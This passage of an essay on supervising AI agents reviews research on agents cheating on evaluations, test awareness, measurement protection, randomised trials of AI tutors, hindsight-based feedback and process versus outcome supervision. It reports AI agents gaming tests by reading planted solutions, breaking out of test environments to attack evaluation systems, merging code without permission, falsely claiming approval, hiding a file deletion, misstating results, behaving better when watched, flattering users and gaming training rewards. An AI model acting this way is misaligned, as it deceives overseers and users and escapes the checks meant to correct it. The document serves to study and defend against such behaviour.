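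Later that year Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes of the models' internal activity usually still recovered the right answer, even on questions harder than those used to train the probes. This is encouraging, but the researchers had built in the errors and knew what triggered them. Wen and colleagues had no success with a probe on models without such a trigger.

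### Cheating in current tests

Researchers now have real examples of agents cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skill, in which an agent must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment while obeying set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action as cheating if the agent takes it as a shortcut to the goal. AISI used another model to flag such actions in the log of each run.

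The UK's AISI tested five models, and all of them cheated in some of their runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 7.8 and 14.1 percent, over 475 runs per model. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and thinks the way developers train a model matters a great deal.

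The models didn't consistently admit what they had done when AISI asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Greenblatt's agents admitted skipped work more readily, perhaps because an unfinished task is easier to recognize than a forbidden action. AISI also acknowledges that some of the models may have misunderstood the rules.

The models' visible reasoning also did not reliably reveal cheating. They often cheated without mentioning it there, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of the cheating episodes it examined. Reading transcripts may therefore catch most cases with some models and far fewer with others.

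In one of AISI's tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The agent went outside the test and tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Most of the cheating in these tests isn't strictly measurement tampering. An agent that finds the string on the internet has submitted the right string, and the record of its success is accurate, but the tester would be wrong to infer that the agent can do the hacking. Premise 2 therefore needs widening to include agents that pass a check without tampering with it, by a route the tester didn't intend. This invalidates a test of ability, but it may not matter to a customer who wants a working program and doesn't care where the agent found it.

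Cheating can leave testers with no usable estimate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes it half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, so it calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

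| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Counting every attempt that involved cheating as a failure is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

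Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 logs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of their attempts on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1 percent honestly. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Even so, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four showed signs of cheating more when told not to. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in only 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so the result can depend heavily on which models an auditor examines and how closely.

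These rates reflect both what agents can do and what they are inclined to do. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) measured only ability. The researchers told agents built on three leading models to look for ways of passing 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. The agents succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 percent, even though they couldn't see the checking code. A model decided which passes were cheats, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked 49 of the affected tasks by hand.

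Agents also get around checks in ordinary use. Transluce found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 percent of the coding sessions it examined. Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without permission, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

### Planted answers and an access log

Most of these counts depend on a person or model reading a log and deciding whether the agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting opportunities to cheat in 89 tasks adapted from Terminal Bench, a leading test of command-line work.

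1. A script copies the task's reference solution and its tests into a folder that the agent can open, with a short note explaining what the files are.
2. A monitoring program starts recording every attempt to read or change the planted files.
3. The agent attempts the task as usual.
4. When it stops, the checking script looks at the record. Any access to the files counts as cheating.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had earlier applied the same method to text-based games. Roth and colleagues call their version "sound but not complete". Every flag corresponds to a real access, but an agent that cheats in another way counts as honest, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

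When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5 percent of its runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 percent. With a general instruction to avoid unintended solutions, the rate fell to 15.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0 percent for GLM-5.2, but rose to 59.8 percent for Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped when told not to access files containing solutions or tests. Gemini cheated in 16.3 percent of runs even when the instruction named the forbidden folder.

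Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because developers usually don't know which weakness an agent will find. Agents tended to cheat more on harder tasks. Half of the first accesses to the files came within the first quarter of the run, which suggests many agents found them while looking around rather than after honest attempts had failed.

The log shows that an agent opened a file, but not that it broke a rule. The note in the folder describes the files but does not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests, which contained the full solution, and offered to redo the work without them. The method counts this run as cheating, even though the user would have known what had happened. The runs with explicit prohibitions are better evidence that an agent is willing to break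 rules.

### Why a low rate needs care

Some of the newest models cheat very rarely in published tests. The testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results, in December 2026. It lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it was 62.8 percent, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

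The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is too large to ignore when choosing a model, but the low figure is an average over only 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would also score 0.8 percent. Gray Swan's definition is also broad enough to include harm that doesn't involve falsifying a measurement. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

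A model's cheating rate can vary widely from one test to another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models in their study on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating, and all four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, a set of programming problems, the same models cheated at most 2 percent of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated the most with the planted files and the least on ImpossibleBench. Thaman found that models with rates near zero on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a model's rate may stay low only while it can manage the tasks honestly.

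An agent may also behave better because it recognizes a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment on a task with a planted shortcut. Adding one line that told the agent the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent.

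This quick experiment covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The drop may partly reflect a clearer instruction, because the line told the agent that someone cared how it solved the problem, as well as good behaviour for an audience. The weak response from Fable 5.1 doesn't settle this, because a newer model might also be better at taking a hint.

On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same score. Fable's explanations of its solutions sounded right, so peralice at first suspected that the graders were wrongly flagging honest runs, but then found that Fable had misstated the numbers in its own code. Fable also cheated on an ordinary task whose grader was unintentionally flawed.

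*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for test awareness inside its models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined audit transcripts, and a judge model scored them. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a close relative of Fable 5.2, and 36 percent of those for Opus 5.5, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. Anthropic's published results give little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much, and cheema argues that Anthropic should measure this.

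Without that measurement, nobody can convert a test rate into a rate for real work. If Fable 5.2 recognized every Gray Swan scenario as a test and reacted as strongly as it did to peralice's added line, its 4.1 percent rate would correspond to about 20 percent when it didn't suspect a test. Neither assumption has direct support, but the calculation shows how much the estimate could depend on them.

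METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught such behaviour and OpenAI had disclosed it. METR might become more concerned if later models appear to misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. Taken too far, this reasoning would make every result bad news. A fall in cheating is good evidence of better behaviour if it also appears in checks that the agent doesn't recognize and that developers haven't used in training.

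### Protecting the instrument

The most direct answer to premise 2 is to use instruments that the agent can't alter. In Thaman's benchmark, simple protections of this general kind lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7 percent in relative terms), so it fell from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The agents completed as many tasks as before. ThinkingBox's hidden command for collecting the final records follows the same principle.

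Preventing the agent from altering a measurement protects the record but not the thing being measured. The thief in the vault, for example, never touches the camera. Similarly, if the hotel judges quietness by a guest survey that the agent can't edit, the agent can still offer vouchers to guests who give high marks. The survey then accurately records high marks from guests who slept badly. The overseer also has to test again whether the agent can alter the record when a more capable model arrives. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a security evaluation.

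Overseers can also take several measurements. Suppose each instrument wrongly shows "quiet" for a share e of noisy rooms, the instruments err independently, and the agent manages to fool all of them at once in a share t of noisy rooms. With n instruments, the share of noisy rooms that pass every check is

t + (1 − t) × eⁿ

If e is 10 percent and t is 2 percent, one instrument passes 11.8 percent of noisy rooms, two pass 3.0 percent and three pass 2.1 percent. Even a hundred instruments would still pass at least 2 percent. Adding instruments quickly reduces honest errors, but it reduces tampering only if the whole set becomes harder to fool. A second copy of the meter file adds almost nothing if the agent can edit both. Asking the guest adds more, because changing the guest's answer would take something quite different from editing a file.

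Different kinds of measurement can overlap in what they detect. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared hidden tests, model judges and a program that detects edits to the test files. The judges were highly effective in clear cases, and adding the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Hiding a check keeps the agent from knowing what to alter, though it doesn't limit what the agent is able to do. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, and Roth and colleagues did not warn their agents about the monitoring program. But an agent that suspects it is being tested can change its behavior even if it never finds the check, and a planted shortcut can raise that suspicion.

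Checking samples of real work avoids this, because a job doesn't have to contain any sign that it will be checked. An agent that behaves well whenever it might be observed would then have to behave well all the time. OpenAI comes close to this before releasing a model. According to Transformer, the company takes real conversations with an existing model and has the new model respond instead. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to.

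A check, like a reviewer's approval, stays informative longer if developers don't train on it. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models against their visible reasoning, because that would teach them to hide their intentions. Developers can instead try to make agents less inclined to cheat. For example, a training method called MONA rewards an agent for steps an overseer approves of, not for the later results of those steps.

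Each of these protections produces another record. For example, the log of file accesses in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench comes from a program running in the same environment as the agent, so premise 2 applies to it too. A second monitor could watch the first, but it would also need to be watched. At some point the overseer has to accept something without measuring it further.

Checking can reasonably stop once an engineer has established what the agent can access. The engineer can list the hotel agent's tools and permissions before it starts, when it has had no chance to change anything. If none of them reaches the noise meters, the engineer has a reason to trust the readings that doesn't depend on another meter. Inspection works well here because the list of tools is short.

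The reason is weaker for an agent that can write its own programs, use the internet and find previously unknown security flaws, as the attempt on AISI's systems shows. It is weaker still if other agents built the meters or set the permissions, because the overseer then has to trust those agents' work too. A manager can always spend a night in the room, which is impractical for every guest but would catch an agent that had edited the meter file.

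## Effects that appear late or need a comparison to be seen

Suppose the company follows its agent's memo and makes staff book flights three weeks ahead. Over the next year its travel costs fall from $1 million to $920,000, so the rule seems to have saved $80,000. But fares also fell that year, and without the rule the company would have spent $900,000. The rule therefore cost it $20,000. An overseer can't discover this by querying the accounts, because they only record what the company actually spent.

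A downstream effect is the difference between the two:

effect = outcome with the agent's work − outcome without it

We can see what happens with an agent's action or without it, but never both, so nobody can observe the action's effect in a single case. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Sometimes the missing outcome is easy to guess. If an agent's script erases a hospital's records, the records would almost certainly still exist had the script not run. Guessing is much harder for travel costs or exam results, which change for many reasons at once.

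### Groups chosen by lot

An overseer can still estimate an average effect. Suppose the company has 60 offices and randomly chooses 30 that must follow the rule. Because the choice is random and changes in fares affect both groups, average spending in the other 30 offices estimates what the first 30 would have spent without the rule. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the rule's average effect across the offices, but not its effect on any particular one.

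Letting offices volunteer would bias the comparison, because the volunteers may already be careful with money. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study with this weakness. About 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, an AI maths tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) But the frequent users may have been more motivated, and might have done better even without Goblins.

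Randomly assigned groups also differ by chance, but less as they get larger. If each group has n people, the typical chance difference between their average outcomes is √(2/n) standard deviations. A trial needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many people.

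### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

A trial also has to measure the right outcome. Extra heartbeats are common after a heart attack and can turn into a fatal rhythm disturbance. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a medical review, reports that the trial assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. The investigators stopped this comparison early, after an average follow-up of 10 months. Patients on the drugs had 3.6 times the risk of dying from an arrhythmia (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times the risk of dying from any cause (1.6 to 4.5). Yet the drugs did suppress the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes. A follow-up trial of a third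 drug also ended early, in 1992, because more patients were dying on the drug.

The extra beats were a surrogate measure, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. A doctor treating one patient would have seen the heart trace improve. If the patient later died, the original heart attack would have been an obvious explanation. Only a comparison of deaths in the two groups revealed the harm.

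Philosophers of medicine often use this case to argue that doctors should trust statistics over reasoning about how a drug works. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes Holman's objection that the case is one of massive bias from industry sponsorship and can't support such a general lesson. According to the flecainide review, many doctors also extended the trial's result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial hadn't studied. A trial measures an effect in one setting, and someone still has to judge whether another setting is similar enough for the result to apply.

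### Three trials of AI tutors

A clear, patient explanation is a proxy for learning. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 measured how AI tutors provided by schools or universities affected students' results.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Guided Learning in Google's Gemini | Khanmigo, inside the practice site Khan Academy | Course assistant built on GPT-4o |
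| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| Chosen by lot | Half of the maths classes in each school and grade (48 classes in all) | One or two grades in each of 18 schools | 15 of 30 instructors |
| Comparison group | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Outcome | Maths test written for the trial | School district's maths test | Final course grade |
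| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial, which enrolled 1,763 students. Teachers introduced a topic, had students work on it in pairs with Gemini, then led a class discussion. Teachers in both groups received the same training. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The estimated gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The interval would have been less than half as wide if the researchers could have assigned students individually, because students in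 one class share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together.

In Tennessee, students who were behind in maths used Khan Academy and Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports gains similar to those that earlier research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Although 96 percent of the students tried Khanmigo, the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of exercise sessions that included a mistake. The extra practice may therefore have produced most of the gain, but the trial can't confirm this because the treated grades received the practice and the tutor together.

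The university result is the hardest to interpret. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students. In sections of the same course, access to the AI tutor lowered grades by 0.37 standard deviations and lowered recorded participation in online course activities by 0.90. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5 percent level.

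In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), the education researcher Brendan Bartanen points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. If access affected only the users, their average grade would have had to fall by almost two standard deviations to lower the overall average by 0.29 (0.29 ÷ 0.15 = 1.9), which is hard to believe when most of them hardly used the tool. Either access changed the courses in some other way, or the instructors in the two groups differed by chance, a serious possibility with only 30 instructors. Final grades also depend on how strictly each instructor marks. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the assistant itself harmed learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray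 and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with tools that instructors designed for their own courses.

Reading the tutoring transcripts would not have answered any of these questions. In Sierra Leone, the transcripts look excellent. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1 percent, and students mostly tried to understand the material. But the transcripts would look the same if ordinary lessons had taught the students just as much. In Tennessee, only 14.5 percent of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, yet test scores rose a little. At Maryland, about 85 percent of the students with access left no transcript. The control groups had no transcripts with these tutors, so a reader could not have compared them with the groups that had access.

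The transcripts helped explain the results. Without them, Oreopoulos and Low would not have known how little students used Khanmigo, and a developer might have spent a year improving explanations that few students asked for.

Students' own work can mislead in the same way. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which 75 students, chosen at random, got AI help earlier than 78 others. While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher, after adjusting for earlier homework. On an exam without AI, its adjusted score was 2.47 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An overseer who judged the AI by the homework would have seen an improvement that did not appear on the exam.

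The three tutor trials can't be used to rank the products, because the students, teachers, comparison lessons and tests all differed. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap between +0.26 and −0.37. For a school choosing a tutor, a trial in similar classrooms is better evidence than the highest result from a different setting.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Developers can't run a trial on every answer a model gives in training. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed simulating the consequences of each answer and then asking for feedback. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is a variant of RLHF, which uses people's ratings to train a model.

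Liang and colleagues consider a person who talks to an AI adviser until time k and then acts on the advice for N further steps. The benefit to the person is:

U = Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here r is the benefit at step t, given the state of the world s and the person's action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less. EU(s, z) is the expected value of U when the conversation leaves the world in state s and the person in state of mind z, which affects what the person does next.

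The two ways of judging the advice differ only in where s comes from:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the person's beliefs, b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a world model, P(s | w)

The person's beliefs depend on z, and so on what the adviser told them. The world model is an AI model that predicts outcomes from its own information, w. Developers can leave the conversation out of w.

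Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The cheapest set's listing doesn't give its resolution, and the set has a 20 percent chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, while buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says honestly that the set probably isn't 8K, the shopper expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from buying it and buys nothing. The foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the chatbot claims that the set is 8K, and the shopper is 95 percent sure this is true, the shopper expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and buys it. The foresight value is now 0.9, but the hindsight value is −0.6.

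A rating taken at the end of the conversation reflects the foresight value, so training on it rewards the false claim. The chatbot can raise the rating by giving better advice or by raising the shopper's hopes, and the second is often easier. Training on a rating based on the hindsight value penalises the claim.

Users of the method also have to choose how far ahead to look. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two advisers by at most γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits at one step. If γ is 0.9 and benefits range from 0 to 1, looking 10 steps ahead can miss up to 3.1 units of value out of a possible 10, while looking 50 steps ahead misses less than 0.05. The guarantee depends on late consequences being limited in size and heavily discounted,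 so it is of little use for a drug that may kill a patient after ten months.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated shoppers. Each comparison in the training data came from these steps:

1. A chatbot sees the full details of three products, while the shopper must ask about them.
2. The shopper, played by a larger language model, talks to the chatbot and buys one product or nothing.
3. The shopper learns whether the purchase meets the requirement. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. In a version called oracle hindsight, the shopper gets the full set of information.
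4. The shopper compares this shop's service with another's, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

The ordinary RLHF version left out the third step. Trained this way, a chatbot built on the small model Llama-2-7B earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true value to shoppers was −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating fell to 0.41 and the true value rose to +0.18. The true value was still +0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, so the method didn't depend on a much stronger simulator.

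Two hundred participants then shopped with chatbots built on a slightly newer model. They chose which questions to ask and read answers the chatbots had generated in advance.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
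| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

Partial hindsight reveals the outcome of a choice but not what a better choice would have brought, a weakness that follows from the definition of an effect. In one case, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only a $950 model, although it knew of a suitable one for $770. The shopper bought the expensive one, learned that its racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain. Oracle hindsight can reveal what the cheaper model would have brought, but only because the simulation contains the details of every product.

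These shops are also much simpler than most real settings. The simulator needs only a table of products to check whether a television is 8K, but to simulate the travel rule it would have to predict how staff respond. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort a world model that never sees the conversation. The chatbot can't persuade such a model, but it could still learn to recommend whatever the model wrongly predicts will turn out well.

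*ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on weeks of recorded events instead of simulated ones. After each day of the replay, one version of the system gives the agent a record of its earlier commitments and their outcomes, including how many false alarms it raised. The outcomes are real, but a recording can't show how people would have reacted if the agent had acted differently.

### Learning from live users

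Developers can train a model on what real users do instead of simulating users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests, and releases it if it hasn't got noticeably worse.

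In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Cursor found that agents' edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often and that users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These measures are closer to real effects than a reviewer's first impression, because a user who keeps an edit has usually tried to build on it. They are still proxies, since an edit can stay in the code for months before anyone finds a security hole in it.

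Composer also learned two shortcuts. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the bad score. Cursor then counted invalid calls as failures. Composer next learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply, so Cursor changed the reward.

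Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when they don't get what they need, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users can see, but a single user would probably have taken each of Composer's excessive questions for ordinary caution. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

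On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live use. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

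Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the updated model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

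The A/B test may well have correctly shown that people liked the model. As with the heart drugs, the problem was the choice of outcome. The informal judgment of people who read the model's answers was a better guide than the comparison, because they were looking for something the ratings didn't measure.

### What a longer wait costs

Measuring later outcomes would fix some of these faults, but the results may arrive too late to be useful. Google replaced the model in the Sierra Leone trial with a newer one three weeks before the trial ended. The Maryland trial ran in autumn 2025, and its results came out in October 2026, when much stronger models were available. Schools can still learn something lasting from a trial about how students use a tutor, but the estimated effect may apply to a product that no longer exists.

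Later outcomes are also noisier because more unrelated events have time to affect them. Jackson and colleagues need large batches of data to make progress even when feedback arrives within an hour. A company with 60 offices could detect a large effect of its travel rule after a year, but probably not a 2 percent saving.

It also becomes harder to tell which action caused an outcome, a problem researchers call credit assignment. If travel costs rise, the cause could be a wrong fare in the memo, a bad recommendation or the way a manager announced the rule. Training that rewards or penalises the agent's whole run will reinforce some mistakes and discourage some good steps. However, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be clearer, though less frequent, because the user will be judging a finished result and not a single edit.

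Some harms leave no chance to learn and try again. The investigators in the heart trial looked at their data before the planned end and stopped giving patients the two drugs. Stopping early protected later patients but not those who had already died. A developer can limit such harm by giving a new agent to a few users first, but overseers have to use inspection or simulation to judge an action like erasing the hospital's records before the agent takes it.

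Rewarding later results may also reward longer-lasting deception. Suppose a chatbot could make any of 100 false claims. Customers would see through 60 of them during the conversation and another 30 within a month, but would never discover the last 10. If customers rate the chatbot right after the conversation, 40 of the claims are rewarded. If they rate it a month later, only 10 are. The delay removes most of the incentive to mislead, but the claims still rewarded are the ones customers are least able to detect, and training can make those more common. The dishwasher case is a small example, because the reveal didn't expose the chatbot's silence about the cheaper model.

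The danger is greater if the agent keeps working during the month. An agent that also answers the customer's emails could learn to keep reassuring them until the rating is due. The chatbots in RLHS couldn't do this because they did nothing after the sale. A longer wait is therefore safest when it ends in a fact the agent can't influence, such as a television's resolution, and riskiest when it ends in another opinion from the person the agent has been talking to. MONA instead gives the agent no reward for later results.

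## Supervising the process or the outcome

Giving an agent no reward for later results is one position in an older debate about how to train AI systems. In process supervision, an overseer rewards or approves the steps a model takes to reach a result. In outcome supervision, the overseer rewards or approves the final result, however the model reached it.

Process and outcome are parts of the model's work, while artifacts and effects are kinds of evidence about it. Either part can be judged from either kind of evidence, which gives four combinations. People often confuse the two distinctions because "process" suggests reading the model's work and "outcome" suggests looking at the world.

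| | Judging an artifact | Judging an effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Marking the final answer to a maths problem | Comparing the final booking records with the required ones |
| **Process** | Reading the model's visible reasoning | Watching each tool call as it changes the records |

Marking a maths answer supervises the outcome, but it only compares one number with another and doesn't check any effect in the world. A hotel that checks each change to a booking as the agent makes it supervises the process by checking effects. The hotel can stop the agent after one wrong change instead of finding five at the end.

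An argument for one combination may not hold for another. If marking each step improves a model's maths solutions, that is only weak evidence that a hotel should watch its agent's tool calls.

### Ought's case for the process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) explains why Ought, the organization behind the research assistant Elicit, committed to process supervision. The argument has five premises.

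1. For many important tasks, nobody can observe the outcome soon enough to train on it.
2. People can break these tasks into short steps that an overseer can judge.
3. A capable enough system will learn to game any outcome measure that developers train it on. Supervising the steps avoids this.
4. Once developers have built a system around one approach, they find it hard to switch, especially away from outcomes.
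5. In 2022 it was still unclear which approach would prevail.

They concluded that developers should work on process supervision early, before outcome-based systems became entrenched.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because some work takes a long time to show results. The examples given include forecasting decades ahead and setting policy. Even a company's travel rule takes a year to show results.

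Ought's example for premise 2 is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, discards those that aren't trials or that studied very different people, and combines the rest. An overseer can judge each step without waiting to see whether the person's health improves. Engineers likewise expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. But engineers understand a part partly because they have tested it, so confidence in a process can depend on earlier outcomes. One reader also objected that nobody has laid out the right processes for models to follow, and that a fixed process could keep a model from finding a better one.

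Another reader raised an objection relevant to premise 3, doubting that complicated processes are easier to make safe. This reader expected to find the failures of a system optimized for a known outcome easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of handwritten code. If that is right, overseers should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on process based supervision*, called the label "almost a shell game". The idea is appealing because the AI prints out what it will do next and then does it, so people know what it is doing. However, the printout doesn't show how the AI arrived at the plan, and training on approval can favour plans that only look good. Supervising the process therefore moves the gaming problem from the final result to the single step, which helps only if overseers judge single steps more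 reliably than final results.

Premise 4 rests on the observation that developers can almost always improve a score by optimizing the whole system for it, which makes the separate parts harder to understand. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a process-based system could resist this pressure, because one part would review proposed changes to the others and reject any that blurred their roles. A reader asked why the system's maintainers would include such a rule when they were under pressure to improve results. The reader thought modular systems might survive because they are cheaper. For example, a company building a robotic arm can combine a general vision network with a general control network instead of training its own. Someone replied that a system optimized only for its outcome may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which would give its maintainers their own reason to care about the process.

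### Marking answers and marking steps

Two early experiments compared process and outcome supervision on maths problems. In both, the models produced only text, so the supervision applied only to artifacts.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two copies of a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The first was trained to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people, and the second was trained only on whether its final answers were correct. They were almost equally accurate, with 22.3 percent wrong answers for the first and 23.5 percent for the second. But among solutions that reached the correct answer, people found a mistake in the working of 11.4 percent of the first copy's and 19.8 percent of the second's. One of these solutions included the line "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached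 the correct answer, 12.

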